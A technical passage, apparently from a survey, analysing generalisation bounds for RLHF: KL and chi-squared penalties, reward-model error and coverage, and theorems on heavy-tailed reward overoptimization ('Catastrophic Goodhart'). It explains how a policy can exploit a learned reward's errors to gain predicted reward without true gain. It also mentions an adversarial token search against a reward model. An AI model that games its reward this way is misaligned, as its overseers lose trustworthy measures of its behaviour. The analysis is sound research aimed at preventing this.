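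Limiting the KL divergence of each step does not limit the total divergence from the starting policy. In the first case, ten steps of 8 nats lead to a policy 800 nats from the start, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Moving this far is safe in a bandit loop as long as each policy collects real rewards before the next update, since every step is then based on new evidence. If the centre moved without new data, the later steps would have no new evidence to support them.

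Zitouni and colleagues gradually move their prior towards the current posterior during training, and state that the bound remains valid. For this to be true, they must fix the prior before collecting the trajectories for the next certificate. For all the certificates to hold simultaneously, they would also have to divide $\delta$ among them.

Tasdighi and colleagues use a recursive scheme that moves the prior without discarding the earlier evidence. They split the recorded episodes into portions, and the posterior from one portion becomes the prior for the next. Writing $L(Q)$ for the expected loss under $Q$, the scheme rests on the identity

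$$L(Q_t)=\big[L(Q_t)-\kappa L(Q_{t-1})\big]+\kappa L(Q_{t-1}),\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

A PAC-Bayes bound with $Q_{t-1}$ as the prior limits the bracket, using only portions of the data that were not used to choose $Q_{t-1}$. The previous stage's bound limits the last term. With $\kappa=\frac12$, each new stage halves the looseness inherited from the previous bound. On a simulated humanoid, six stages gave certificates about as tight as those from non-recursive methods with twice as much data.

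## How much of the argument carries over to fine-tuning a language model?

The fine-tuning procedure described at the start, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects data twice. In the first round, people compare responses from one or more language models, and the reward $\hat r$ is learned from these comparisons. In the second, the model in training writes new responses and $\hat r$ scores them. The bandit theorems apply to a single round of data with real outcomes, so their conditions have to be checked against both rounds.

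| | Logged bandit | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The log records what happened | A fitted model predicts it |
| Actions that receive a reward | Those the logging policy took | New responses from the current model |
| Centre of the penalty | Usually the policy that collected the data | A reference model, which may not have written the judged responses |
| KL divergence | Between distributions over decision rules | Between distributions over responses |
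| Weight on the KL divergence | Falls as records accumulate | A constant that developers choose |

### Predicted rewards and fresh samples

RLHF derives a policy from a fitted model's predictions, an approach Sakhi and colleagues call the direct method. Their theorems are for IPS, which instead reweights recorded outcomes.

A language model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a propensity of about $10^{-30}$. If we truncate propensities at 0.01, the estimated value of any policy that spreads its probability over so many responses is practically zero. If we don't truncate them, small changes in each token's probability multiply into enormous importance weights.

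The direct method's weakness is that its error may not shrink with more data, as in the ZOZOTOWN test. Suppose a model's responses have an average predicted reward of 0.8 and an average true reward of 0.6. If we sample 1,000 responses, their average predicted reward will probably be within 0.03 of 0.8, and with a million it will probably be within 0.001. But we can't detect the 0.2 gap from the predicted rewards, however many responses we sample.

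Because the current model generates fresh responses for $\hat r$ to score, we can average the scores without importance weights. (Developers often reuse a batch for several updates and correct for this with weights, but those weights compare the model with a version only a few updates old.) The average is as precise as if we ran the new policy in a bandit, however far the model has moved. So the argument that straying from the logging policy makes the estimate noisy doesn't apply to the second round of data. It still matters in the first round, because $\hat r$ was trained only on judgments of the responses that people compared.

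### The reference model and the coefficient

In the bandit experiments, the logging policy both collected the data and served as the centre of the prior. In RLHF, the model that generated the judged responses can differ from the reference model, for example when a developer uses a reward model that someone else trained on another model's responses. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are in a style that makes up only 0.1% of the judged responses. A policy identical to the reference then has zero KL divergence from it, but $\hat r$ has almost no training data for half of that policy's responses.

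Fine-tuning also uses a different divergence, the KL between action distributions rather than between parameter distributions. The action-level KL is often far smaller, so giving it the weight that a PAC-Bayes bound prescribes would generally subtract too little for the bound to be valid.

The PAC-Bayes weight falls as data accumulate, but developers choose $\beta$ in other ways. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They used no KL penalty with 7,500 school-level problems, and a coefficient of 0.001, taken from an existing recipe, with 8,523 harder ones. Zhu and colleagues also used no penalty, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training questions, depending on the subject. The amount of data does not explain these choices, but if the penalty's purpose is to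 guard against errors in $\hat r$, it makes sense to use little or none when a program can check the answers.

A parameter-level KL accounts for the risk of choosing a policy that scored well only by chance on a limited sample. An action-level KL can help when the reward $\hat r$ is wrong for some responses, if it keeps the model on responses for which $\hat r$ is accurate. More prompts and sampled responses reduce the risk of choosing a lucky policy, but they don't make $\hat r$ more accurate.

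### A bound with three terms

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates these errors. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, which like $\hat r$ lies between 0 and 1. The developer would like to know the true penalized objective

$$J^*(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r^*(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

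The developer can compute only an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ from $n$ prompts with $K$ sampled responses each. It differs from $J^*$ because it averages over a finite sample, uses $\hat r$ instead of $r^*$, and clips the KL penalty. The penalty for one response is $\beta$ times the log ratio $\ell=\log\pi(a\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)$. A few responses can have extreme log ratios that destabilize training, so developers commonly clip $\ell$ to $[-b, b]$.

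Changing one of these features at a time gives two intermediate objectives between $\hat J$ and $J^*$. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the three steps. For a prior $P$ that does not depend on the evaluation prompts or responses, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$|\hat J(Q)-J^*(Q)|\;\le\;S+\mathbb E_{\pi\sim Q}[C(\pi)]\;\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\max(0,|\ell|-b)\big],$$

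$$S=(1+2\beta b)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(8/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$S$ is the sampling term and the only term that contains the parameter-level KL. The second term is the reward-shift error. It contains $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on the kind of responses people judged, and a coverage factor $C(\pi)$. The last term is the error from clipping.

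A KL divergence is never negative, so a policy's true reward is at least $J^*$. Subtracting the three terms from $\hat J$ therefore also gives a lower bound on the true reward.

### The sampling term

Suppose a developer has saved 100 versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and wants to pick the best. The evaluation uses 10,000 new prompts and four responses to each from every checkpoint, or four million responses in total. With a uniform prior over the checkpoints, the KL divergence of any single choice is $\log100\approx4.61$. For $\delta=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$ and $b=10$,

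$$S=3\times1.5\times\sqrt{\frac{4.61+5.08}{20{,}000}}\approx0.10.$$

Choosing among many checkpoints increases the term only a little. With 10,000 checkpoints it would be 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the corresponding theorem for one policy fixed in advance.

The factor of 3 comes from the KL penalty. Each response contributes a reward between 0 and 1, minus a clipped penalty between $-\beta b$ and $\beta b$, so its contribution spans a range of $1+2\beta b=3$. Without a penalty, the sampling term would be 0.033. The action-level penalty loosens this part of the bound because it also has to be estimated.

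More prompts help more than additional responses to the same prompts. Unlimited responses to the 10,000 prompts would reduce the term only to 0.066, and one response to each of 40,000 prompts would reduce it to the same value. But a new prompt can take more compute to process than another response. If it takes $\rho$ times as much, Tang and colleagues' formula gives $\rho^{2/3}$ as the best number of responses per prompt when $\rho$ is above 1, so the best number is four if a new prompt takes eight times as much compute.

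The theorem's proof chooses a free parameter after $Q$ is known, but the underlying inequality requires that parameter to be fixed in advance. The proof still holds when $Q$ selects a single checkpoint and the prior is uniform over $M$ checkpoints, because the KL divergence is then always $\log M$ and we know the best parameter beforehand. For general posteriors, a union bound over a grid of parameter values would fix the proof and make the margin slightly larger.

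### The reward-shift term

The reward-shift error compares two objectives that use the same policy and the same exact KL penalty. Their penalties are equal and cancel, which leaves only the average reward error on the model's own responses. Write $e=\hat r-r^*$, and let $w$ be the probability of a prompt and response under the current policy divided by its probability in the judged data. Then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}[w\,e].$$

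The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its two factors:

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}[w\,e]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{data}}[e^2]}.$$

The second factor is $\varepsilon$. The mean squared weight is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the current policy's data from the judged data, so the first factor is

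$$C(\pi)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

With a coverage factor of 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the reward-shift term is 1.0. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this term alone makes the bound vacuous. Evaluating on a million prompts instead of 10,000 would shrink the sampling term from 0.10 to 0.01 but would not change the reward-shift term.

An error this large can occur. Suppose that, for every prompt, $\hat r$ gives a score of 1 to 1% of the judged responses whose true reward is 0, and is exactly right about the rest. Its mean squared error is then 0.01, so $\varepsilon=0.1$. A policy that writes only the misjudged responses, in the proportions found in the judged data, has a weight of 100 on each of them and a coverage factor of 10. Its average predicted reward is 1 and its average true reward is 0. If $\hat r$ were instead wrong by 0.1 on every response, $\varepsilon$ would still be 0.1,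 but the actual error would be only 0.1 and the bound ten times too large. The theorem has to allow for the worst case because $\varepsilon$ does not show which responses have the errors.

The KL penalty can still help despite the cancellation, because it affects which policy training produces, and a policy nearer the reference may have better coverage. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coverage factor. In the earlier example of an action that the logging policy took once in a million rounds, the KL divergence was only 0.08 but the coverage factor was about 10.

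The gap widens as the response gets longer. In the earlier example, where the policy shifts every choice from 50% to 55%, a sequence of 1,000 steps has a KL divergence of 5 nats and a coverage factor of 145.

Tang and colleagues also bound the coverage factor by a product of one factor for prompts and one for responses. If programming questions make up 1% of the prompts in the judged data and 20% after deployment, the factor for prompts is 2.2, even if the model has not changed. A penalty on the model's distance from the reference therefore can't reduce it.

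New judgments can reduce the reward-shift term. If a tenth of the judged responses come from the current model, on the same mix of prompts, no weight can exceed 10 and the coverage factor is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. The reward-shift term in the example would fall from 1.0 to 0.32 if the reward model fits the new responses as well as the old ones, so that its error on the enlarged dataset is still 0.1. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting judgments on responses close to what the current policy writes, but they don't derive how many a developer needs.

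Developers also usually can't compute $\varepsilon$, because it measures the distance from the true reward, and comparisons only show which of two responses people prefer. In the usual statistical model of such comparisons, adding a constant to the rewards of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities, so the data can't determine that constant. The theorem shows how a reward model's error grows as the policy moves, but not the starting error that a certificate would need.

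### The clipping term

The third term is $\beta$ times the average amount by which log ratios exceed the limit $b$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $b=10$, if 1% of responses have a log ratio of 30 and the rest stay within the limit, the term is $0.1\times0.01\times20=0.02$. If a log ratio of 30 is typical, the term is about 2. More data does not reduce this term, because the clipped objective differs from the exact one.

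A higher limit reduces the clipping term but widens the range in the sampling term. For a policy fixed in advance, the best limit is the value exceeded by a certain share of responses. This share shrinks as the sample grows, and is about 4.4% with 10,000 prompts and four responses each. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing the limit from the evaluation responses, but acknowledge that this is a heuristic because their theorems assume a limit fixed beforehand.

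In this bound, the KL penalty toward the reference increases the sampling term and causes the clipping error, so it can help only by lowering the coverage factor.

### An analysis with known rewards

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies almost the same objective using algorithmic stability instead of PAC-Bayes. A training method is stable if replacing one training prompt hardly changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. The policy's score on the training prompts must then be close to its average score on new ones. This argument needs no prior and contains no parameter-level KL.

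They assume that the true reward is available for every response and is a linear function of known features, $r^*(x,a)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,a)$. The policies have the matching form

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)\big),$$

after dividing the rewards by $\beta$. The best policy under the penalized objective then has exactly the parameters of the reward, $\theta^*$. The gradient of the objective on the training prompts is

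$$V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's responses, averaged over those prompts. If the prompts are varied enough for this matrix to be invertible, the gradient is zero only at $\theta^*$. Training to convergence then finds the best policy exactly, from a finite number of prompts.

Exact recovery is possible only because the rewards have no error. If training used $\hat r=\hat\theta\cdot\phi$ instead, the same argument would show that it converges exactly to $\hat\theta$, however far $\hat\theta$ is from $\theta^*$.

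Li and colleagues also treat the more realistic case in which the training prompts do not cover every direction of the feature space. If the uncovered part of any response's features shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of features. "Coverage" here means that the training prompts reveal the relevant features, whereas in the bound of Tang and colleagues it means that people have judged the kind of responses the model now writes.

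When training stops after $T$ steps, the theorem adds an error of order $T^{-1/4}$ if each step uses all the prompts and $T^{-1/8}$ if each step uses one. With 10,000 prompts, reducing this error to the order of $1/\sqrt n$ would take about $10^8$ steps in the first case and $10^{16}$ in the second, far more than in practical training runs. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, and their results agree with the predicted rate in $n$.

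In this analysis, the action-level penalty reduces the bound on sampling error. Dividing the rewards by a smaller $\beta$ allows larger parameters. If $\beta$ falls to a tenth of its value and the feature covariances stay the same, the largest term in the bound roughly triples when converted back to the original reward scale. A heavier penalty makes the learned policy less sensitive to individual prompts, but it also changes the target, because the bound compares the policy with the best one under the penalized objective. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring errors in the assumed form of the reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

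### Could the parameter-level KL be small enough?

In the example with 100 checkpoints, the KL divergence was small because the developer fixed a short list before the evaluation. Certifying a model on the same prompts that trained it is much harder, because the prior has to assign probability to every model that training might have produced.

Tang and colleagues derive a formula for this case by treating the late steps of training as a random walk around a good solution. The formula is a KL divergence between two Gaussians, and every parameter contributes to it. Halving the standard deviation of every parameter alone gives a divergence of about 2.5 billion nats for a model with eight billion parameters, by the earlier formula for Gaussians.

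Published bounds avoid this by compressing the model, so that the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to specify the model. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained models with up to about 800 million parameters from random starting values and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Their margin is the formula given earlier for Zhu and colleagues, multiplied by the range of the loss and without the allowance for sampled answers. They counted each document as one example because the words within a document depend on each other. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA) alone, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them, the bound on the error rate for predicting the next token was vacuous. Restricting the corrections further, to a random low-dimensional subspace, made the bound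 informative.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends non-vacuous bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters by treating tokens as the data points. It also notes that the compression needed for document-level bounds made models write low-quality text. Both papers bound how well a model predicts text, not the reward of the responses it writes.

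Fine-tuning has an advantage over training from scratch because the base model can serve as a fixed starting point, leaving the prior to describe only the update. The table uses Lotfi and colleagues' margin for a loss between 0 and 1 at 95% confidence. Each trained parameter takes 16 bits, except in the third row. The last column gives the number of prompts at which the margin is 0.1.

| Update | Bits | Cost in nats | Prompts needed |
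|---|---|---|---|
| 13 parameters | 208 | 155 | 7,900 |
| 120 parameters | 1,920 | 1,346 | 67,000 |
| A compressed update of 7,000 bits | 7,000 | 4,870 | 244,000 |
| Smallest standard LoRA for an eight-billion-parameter model | 48 million | 33 million | 1.7 billion |
| All parameters of a 7.6-billion-parameter model | 122 billion | 84 billion | 4.2 trillion |

The 13-parameter update comes from Morris and colleagues. They multiply a short trainable vector by fixed random matrices to produce corrections throughout the model, and can share the same vector across layers. Training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, improved a model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems, and training 120 parameters brought it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because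 a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and the model has to learn them all in supervised training. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per response, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

They did not compute a bound, but we can estimate one. Zhu and colleagues' formula gives a margin of 0.12 for 7,500 problems with 64 sampled answers each. If accuracy on the training problems were also 91%, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems would be about 79%, slightly above the untrained model's 76%.

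This calculation requires that the base model was not already trained on the fine-tuning problems, since the prior must not depend on the data. That isn't certain here, because Morris and colleagues cite evidence that the Qwen family, which includes their model, may have been trained on similar problems. The same requirement applies to any bound that uses a public model as its starting point and a public dataset as its sample.

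Zhu and colleagues' bounds are informative because their updates are short. Even the smallest standard LoRA gave vacuous bounds for the same four-billion-parameter model, however coarsely they rounded the LoRA's values. In the three subjects other than database queries, compressing the model lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, and the margin for the limited number of questions was another 7 to 8 points. For database queries, with 2.5 million training questions, the losses totaled 8 points.

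Prompts offer another small set of choices. Developers often leave the model unchanged and search for an instruction that makes it perform better. With a uniform prior over instructions of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the KL term for a single instruction is about 1,150 nats, which gives a margin of 0.76 with 1,000 examples. A prior that favours plausible text, averaging 2 nats per token, would reduce the margin to 0.32. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also uses more informative priors to obtain non-vacuous bounds from small datasets.

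### What such a certificate covers

The parameter-level KL can therefore be small enough for a tiny update, a short list of checkpoints or a short instruction, but not for an unrestricted change to a whole model. A developer with spare prompts can avoid this problem by fixing the model before anyone looks at them, then using them for evaluation. The description length then drops out of the bound, which Zhu and colleagues prove for prompts from a new source. With 10,000 such prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is 0.015, regardless of how many parameters the model has or how far training moved them.

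These margins all concern sampling error in the reward the developer measures, which can differ from the reward used in training. Zhu and colleagues trained the database model on a three-level reward and then certified its accuracy. A developer could similarly train on a learned reward, have people rate a sample of the final model's responses, and certify the average rating. The reward-shift term would then disappear, because the certificate would rest on observed outcomes, as in the bandit. Without such ratings, the true reward can be low even when the certificate on the learned reward is tight.

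A short update doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Suppose the update is a single number that multiplies all the scores the model uses to compute its token probabilities. A large value makes the model always write its most probable next token. The update takes 16 bits and accounts for about 17 nats in the bound. If the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, a 500-token response has an importance weight of $2^{500}$. The KL divergence from the reference is 347 nats, and if the reference model wrote the judged responses, the coverage factor is $2^{250}$. The rule that the parameter-level KL is at least as large as the action-level KL still holds, because the action-level KL in that rule is measured from the mixture of all models in the prior, not from the reference model alone. That mixture already includes the altered model with a small probability.

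One could instead certify the reward model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for models that judge whether a response is safe. It adapts existing safety models with small updates and bounds their risk on the outputs of a separate, fixed language model. For a judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", an error rate of 1% is the same as a root-mean-square error of 0.1, so such a bound could supply the $\varepsilon$ in the theorem of Tang and colleagues. But the certificate holds only while the model that writes the responses stays fixed. If developers train that model with the judge as its reward, they have to multiply $\varepsilon$ by the coverage factor, and at a factor of 10 even an error rate of 1% gives no guarantee.

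## When does a small KL divergence keep a learned reward trustworthy?

Tang and colleagues' bound multiplies the reward model's error by a factor based on the chi-squared divergence. Developers penalize the KL divergence instead, but a policy with a small KL divergence can have a huge chi-squared divergence. Another bound uses only the KL divergence, but it depends on how common the reward model's largest errors are, which can't be inferred from its average error.

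### Errors with light tails

Write $e=\hat r-r^*$ for the reward model's error on a response and $\mu$ for its average under the reference policy. Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, which means that for every $\lambda$

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\lambda(e-\mu))\big]\le\exp(\lambda^2\sigma^2/2).$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality, so the condition rules out extreme errors that are much more common than a normal distribution would produce. We can now apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to responses instead of decision rules:

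$$\lambda\,(\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mu)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing the best value, $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same inequality to bound how much learned reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence.

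If the error always lies in an interval of length 1, $\sigma$ is at most 1/2 and the bound becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This reaches 1, the length of the interval, at 2 nats, and the bound is vacuous beyond that. A sharper inequality gives $\sqrt{1-\exp(-\mathrm{KL})}$, which never reaches 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.997 at 5.

Two nats is a small divergence for a whole response. Spread over 200 tokens, it allows 0.01 nats per token, which is enough to raise one option in an even choice from 50% to 57%. Sampling 20 responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward, a common alternative to fine-tuning, gives a divergence of about 2.05 nats. At 10 nats, a policy can produce only responses that together make up one in 22,000 of the reference policy's outputs, and the reward model could be wrong about all of them.

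The scale $\sigma$ can also be much larger than the root-mean-square error. Suppose $\hat r$ overrates one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses by 1 and is exactly right about the others. The root-mean-square error is 0.03, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the definition is 0.27. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference can produce overrated responses 39% of the time. The bound limits the increase in overrated responses to 54 percentage points, which covers this case, but using 0.03 in place of $\sigma$ would wrongly lower the limit to 6 points. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about rare errors, which a test of average accuracy can't confirm.

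### Errors with heavy tails

Most reward models have no fixed upper limit on their scores, so we can't assume that errors are bounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can go wrong if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

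Their construction takes a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of responses scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. It keeps the relative probabilities within each of the two groups as they were. Since each favoured response scores more than $t$, the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\hat r>t)}.$$

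With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so this goes to zero as the threshold rises. We can make the constant $c$ as large as we like.

Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a score above a threshold $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$, so the average score is 1.5. In the table, the probability of a score above $t$ rises to $t^{-0.8}$, slightly more than $c/t$, so the gain in average score grows with $t$.

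| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in average learned reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.057 | 16,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 250 million |
| 1 billion | 0.0000063% | 95 | 0.000003 | 4 trillion |

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, it can change by at most 0.004 in the first row and by far less in the others. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose learned reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero and their true reward returns to that of the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ doesn't help, because the learned reward still grows without limit while the penalty goes to zero.

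To apply this to language models, they assume the reward depends only on the finished response. One can then reweight whole responses as above and choose the token probabilities that reproduce the new distribution.

The same problem can occur without a KL penalty. If we keep only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, their average true reward falls back to the average over all responses as the threshold rises. This result requires the error in the learned reward to be independent of the true reward and to have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward.

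### Light tails are not enough

The outcome is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which is $\exp(r^*/\beta)$ times $\exp(e/\beta)$. Because the true reward and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the average true reward, which rises as much as it would with an error-free model at the same $\beta$. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1 across the reference policy's responses. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the learned reward has risen by 2.8, and half of that is a rise in true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, provided it is unbounded to begin with. However, their definition of a light tail includes exponential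 tails, for which the average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ is infinite at small $\beta$, so the argument holds only for somewhat lighter tails.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with variance 4 if the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is then right on average at every level of true reward, and its errors have light tails. Yet as we select for ever higher scores, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the highest scores come from noise on middling responses. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

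Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

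Sampling rarely reaches extreme rewards, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimization method developed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Unlike in the construction above, this gain is small for such a large divergence.

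These tests suggest that the heavy-tailed failure doesn't affect current open reward models, but they measured the tail of the learned reward rather than the tail of its error, and they searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited input length can't have a heavy tail, because it can give only finitely many scores, but the theorem is still relevant if the scores follow a heavy tail over the range training can reach. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

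A developer can rule out the failure by capping the reward, but the cap introduces a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would become insensitive to very large gains and losses.

### Penalties that control rare errors

Each row of the table above has an enormous chi-squared divergence. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

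$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mu\;\le\;s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

If the score in the table is all error, $s$ is 0.87, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 can gain at most 0.27. This bound requires only that the error have finite variance. Unlike $\sigma$ in the KL bound, $s$ is never larger than the root-mean-square error.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this idea to Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$. KL is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to 1, and order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They assume that the chance of a reward further than $t$ from its average falls at least as fast as $2\exp(-(t/K)^\theta)$ for some scale $K$. This includes heavy tails when $\theta$ is below 1, but not power laws like the one in the table. For any order above 1, the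 gain in learned reward is then at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+c_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

where $C$ measures the spread of the rewards and $c_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence therefore prevents unlimited gains. But the bound is always at least $2C$, even for a policy identical to the reference, so it can't show that a small divergence keeps the error small.

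The penalties differ because they favour high-scoring responses to different degrees. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its learned reward. Under a limit on the order-2 divergence, the best policy multiplies the probability by the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, so ten times the excess gives ten times the multiplier. This policy never produces responses whose reward is below the threshold.

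### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a training method, $\chi$PO, by changing direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that Rafael Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy $\pi$ under a KL penalty satisfies

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

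Under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward between them. The constant cancels from this difference when both responses are to the same prompt, so DPO can treat the logarithm as the reward and choose the policy that makes people's recorded preferences most likely.

$\chi$PO replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and clips extreme reward differences. The new function corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. The chi-squared term provides the caution, and the KL term is needed because, under chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the formula that links policy and reward then fails.

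To see why chi-squared provides caution, let $\bar w(\pi)=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the average importance weight over the responses that $\pi$ writes. Suppose the reference policy wrote the judged responses, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on them. As in the theorem of Tang and colleagues, the average error under $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar w(\pi)}$. If the learner subtracts $\beta\,\bar w(\pi)$ from the learned reward, the overestimate that remains is at most

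$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar w(\pi)}-\beta\,\bar w(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however far $\pi$ is from the reference. The penalty grows faster than the possible error, so the learner can't profit much from moving to responses that the reward model misjudges. Following the earlier argument for pessimism, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for any competitor $\pi^*$,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar w(\pi^*)}+\beta\,\bar w(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

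With the best $\beta$ for that competitor, the right side is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar w(\pi^*)}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the competitor's average weight is 2, the shortfall is at most 0.03. A KL penalty can't replace the chi-squared penalty in this argument, because the average weight can be arbitrarily large at any given KL divergence.

The theorem for $\chi$PO has the same structure. For $n$ comparisons, a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, true rewards between 0 and $R$, and $\beta$ tuned to the competitor, the shortfall is at most a constant times

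$$b\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\bar w(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $b$ limits the differences between the rewards that the candidate policies imply. The shortfall is in true reward, with no penalty subtracted. It depends on how well the data cover the competitor, a property that Huang and colleagues call single-policy concentrability. For DPO, they explain, the amount of data needed generally depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When two rewards are far apart, people almost always prefer the same response, and their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

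This guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty, which in effect means that the learner can represent the true reward. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the compared responses came from the reference policy.

### Low error and high regret

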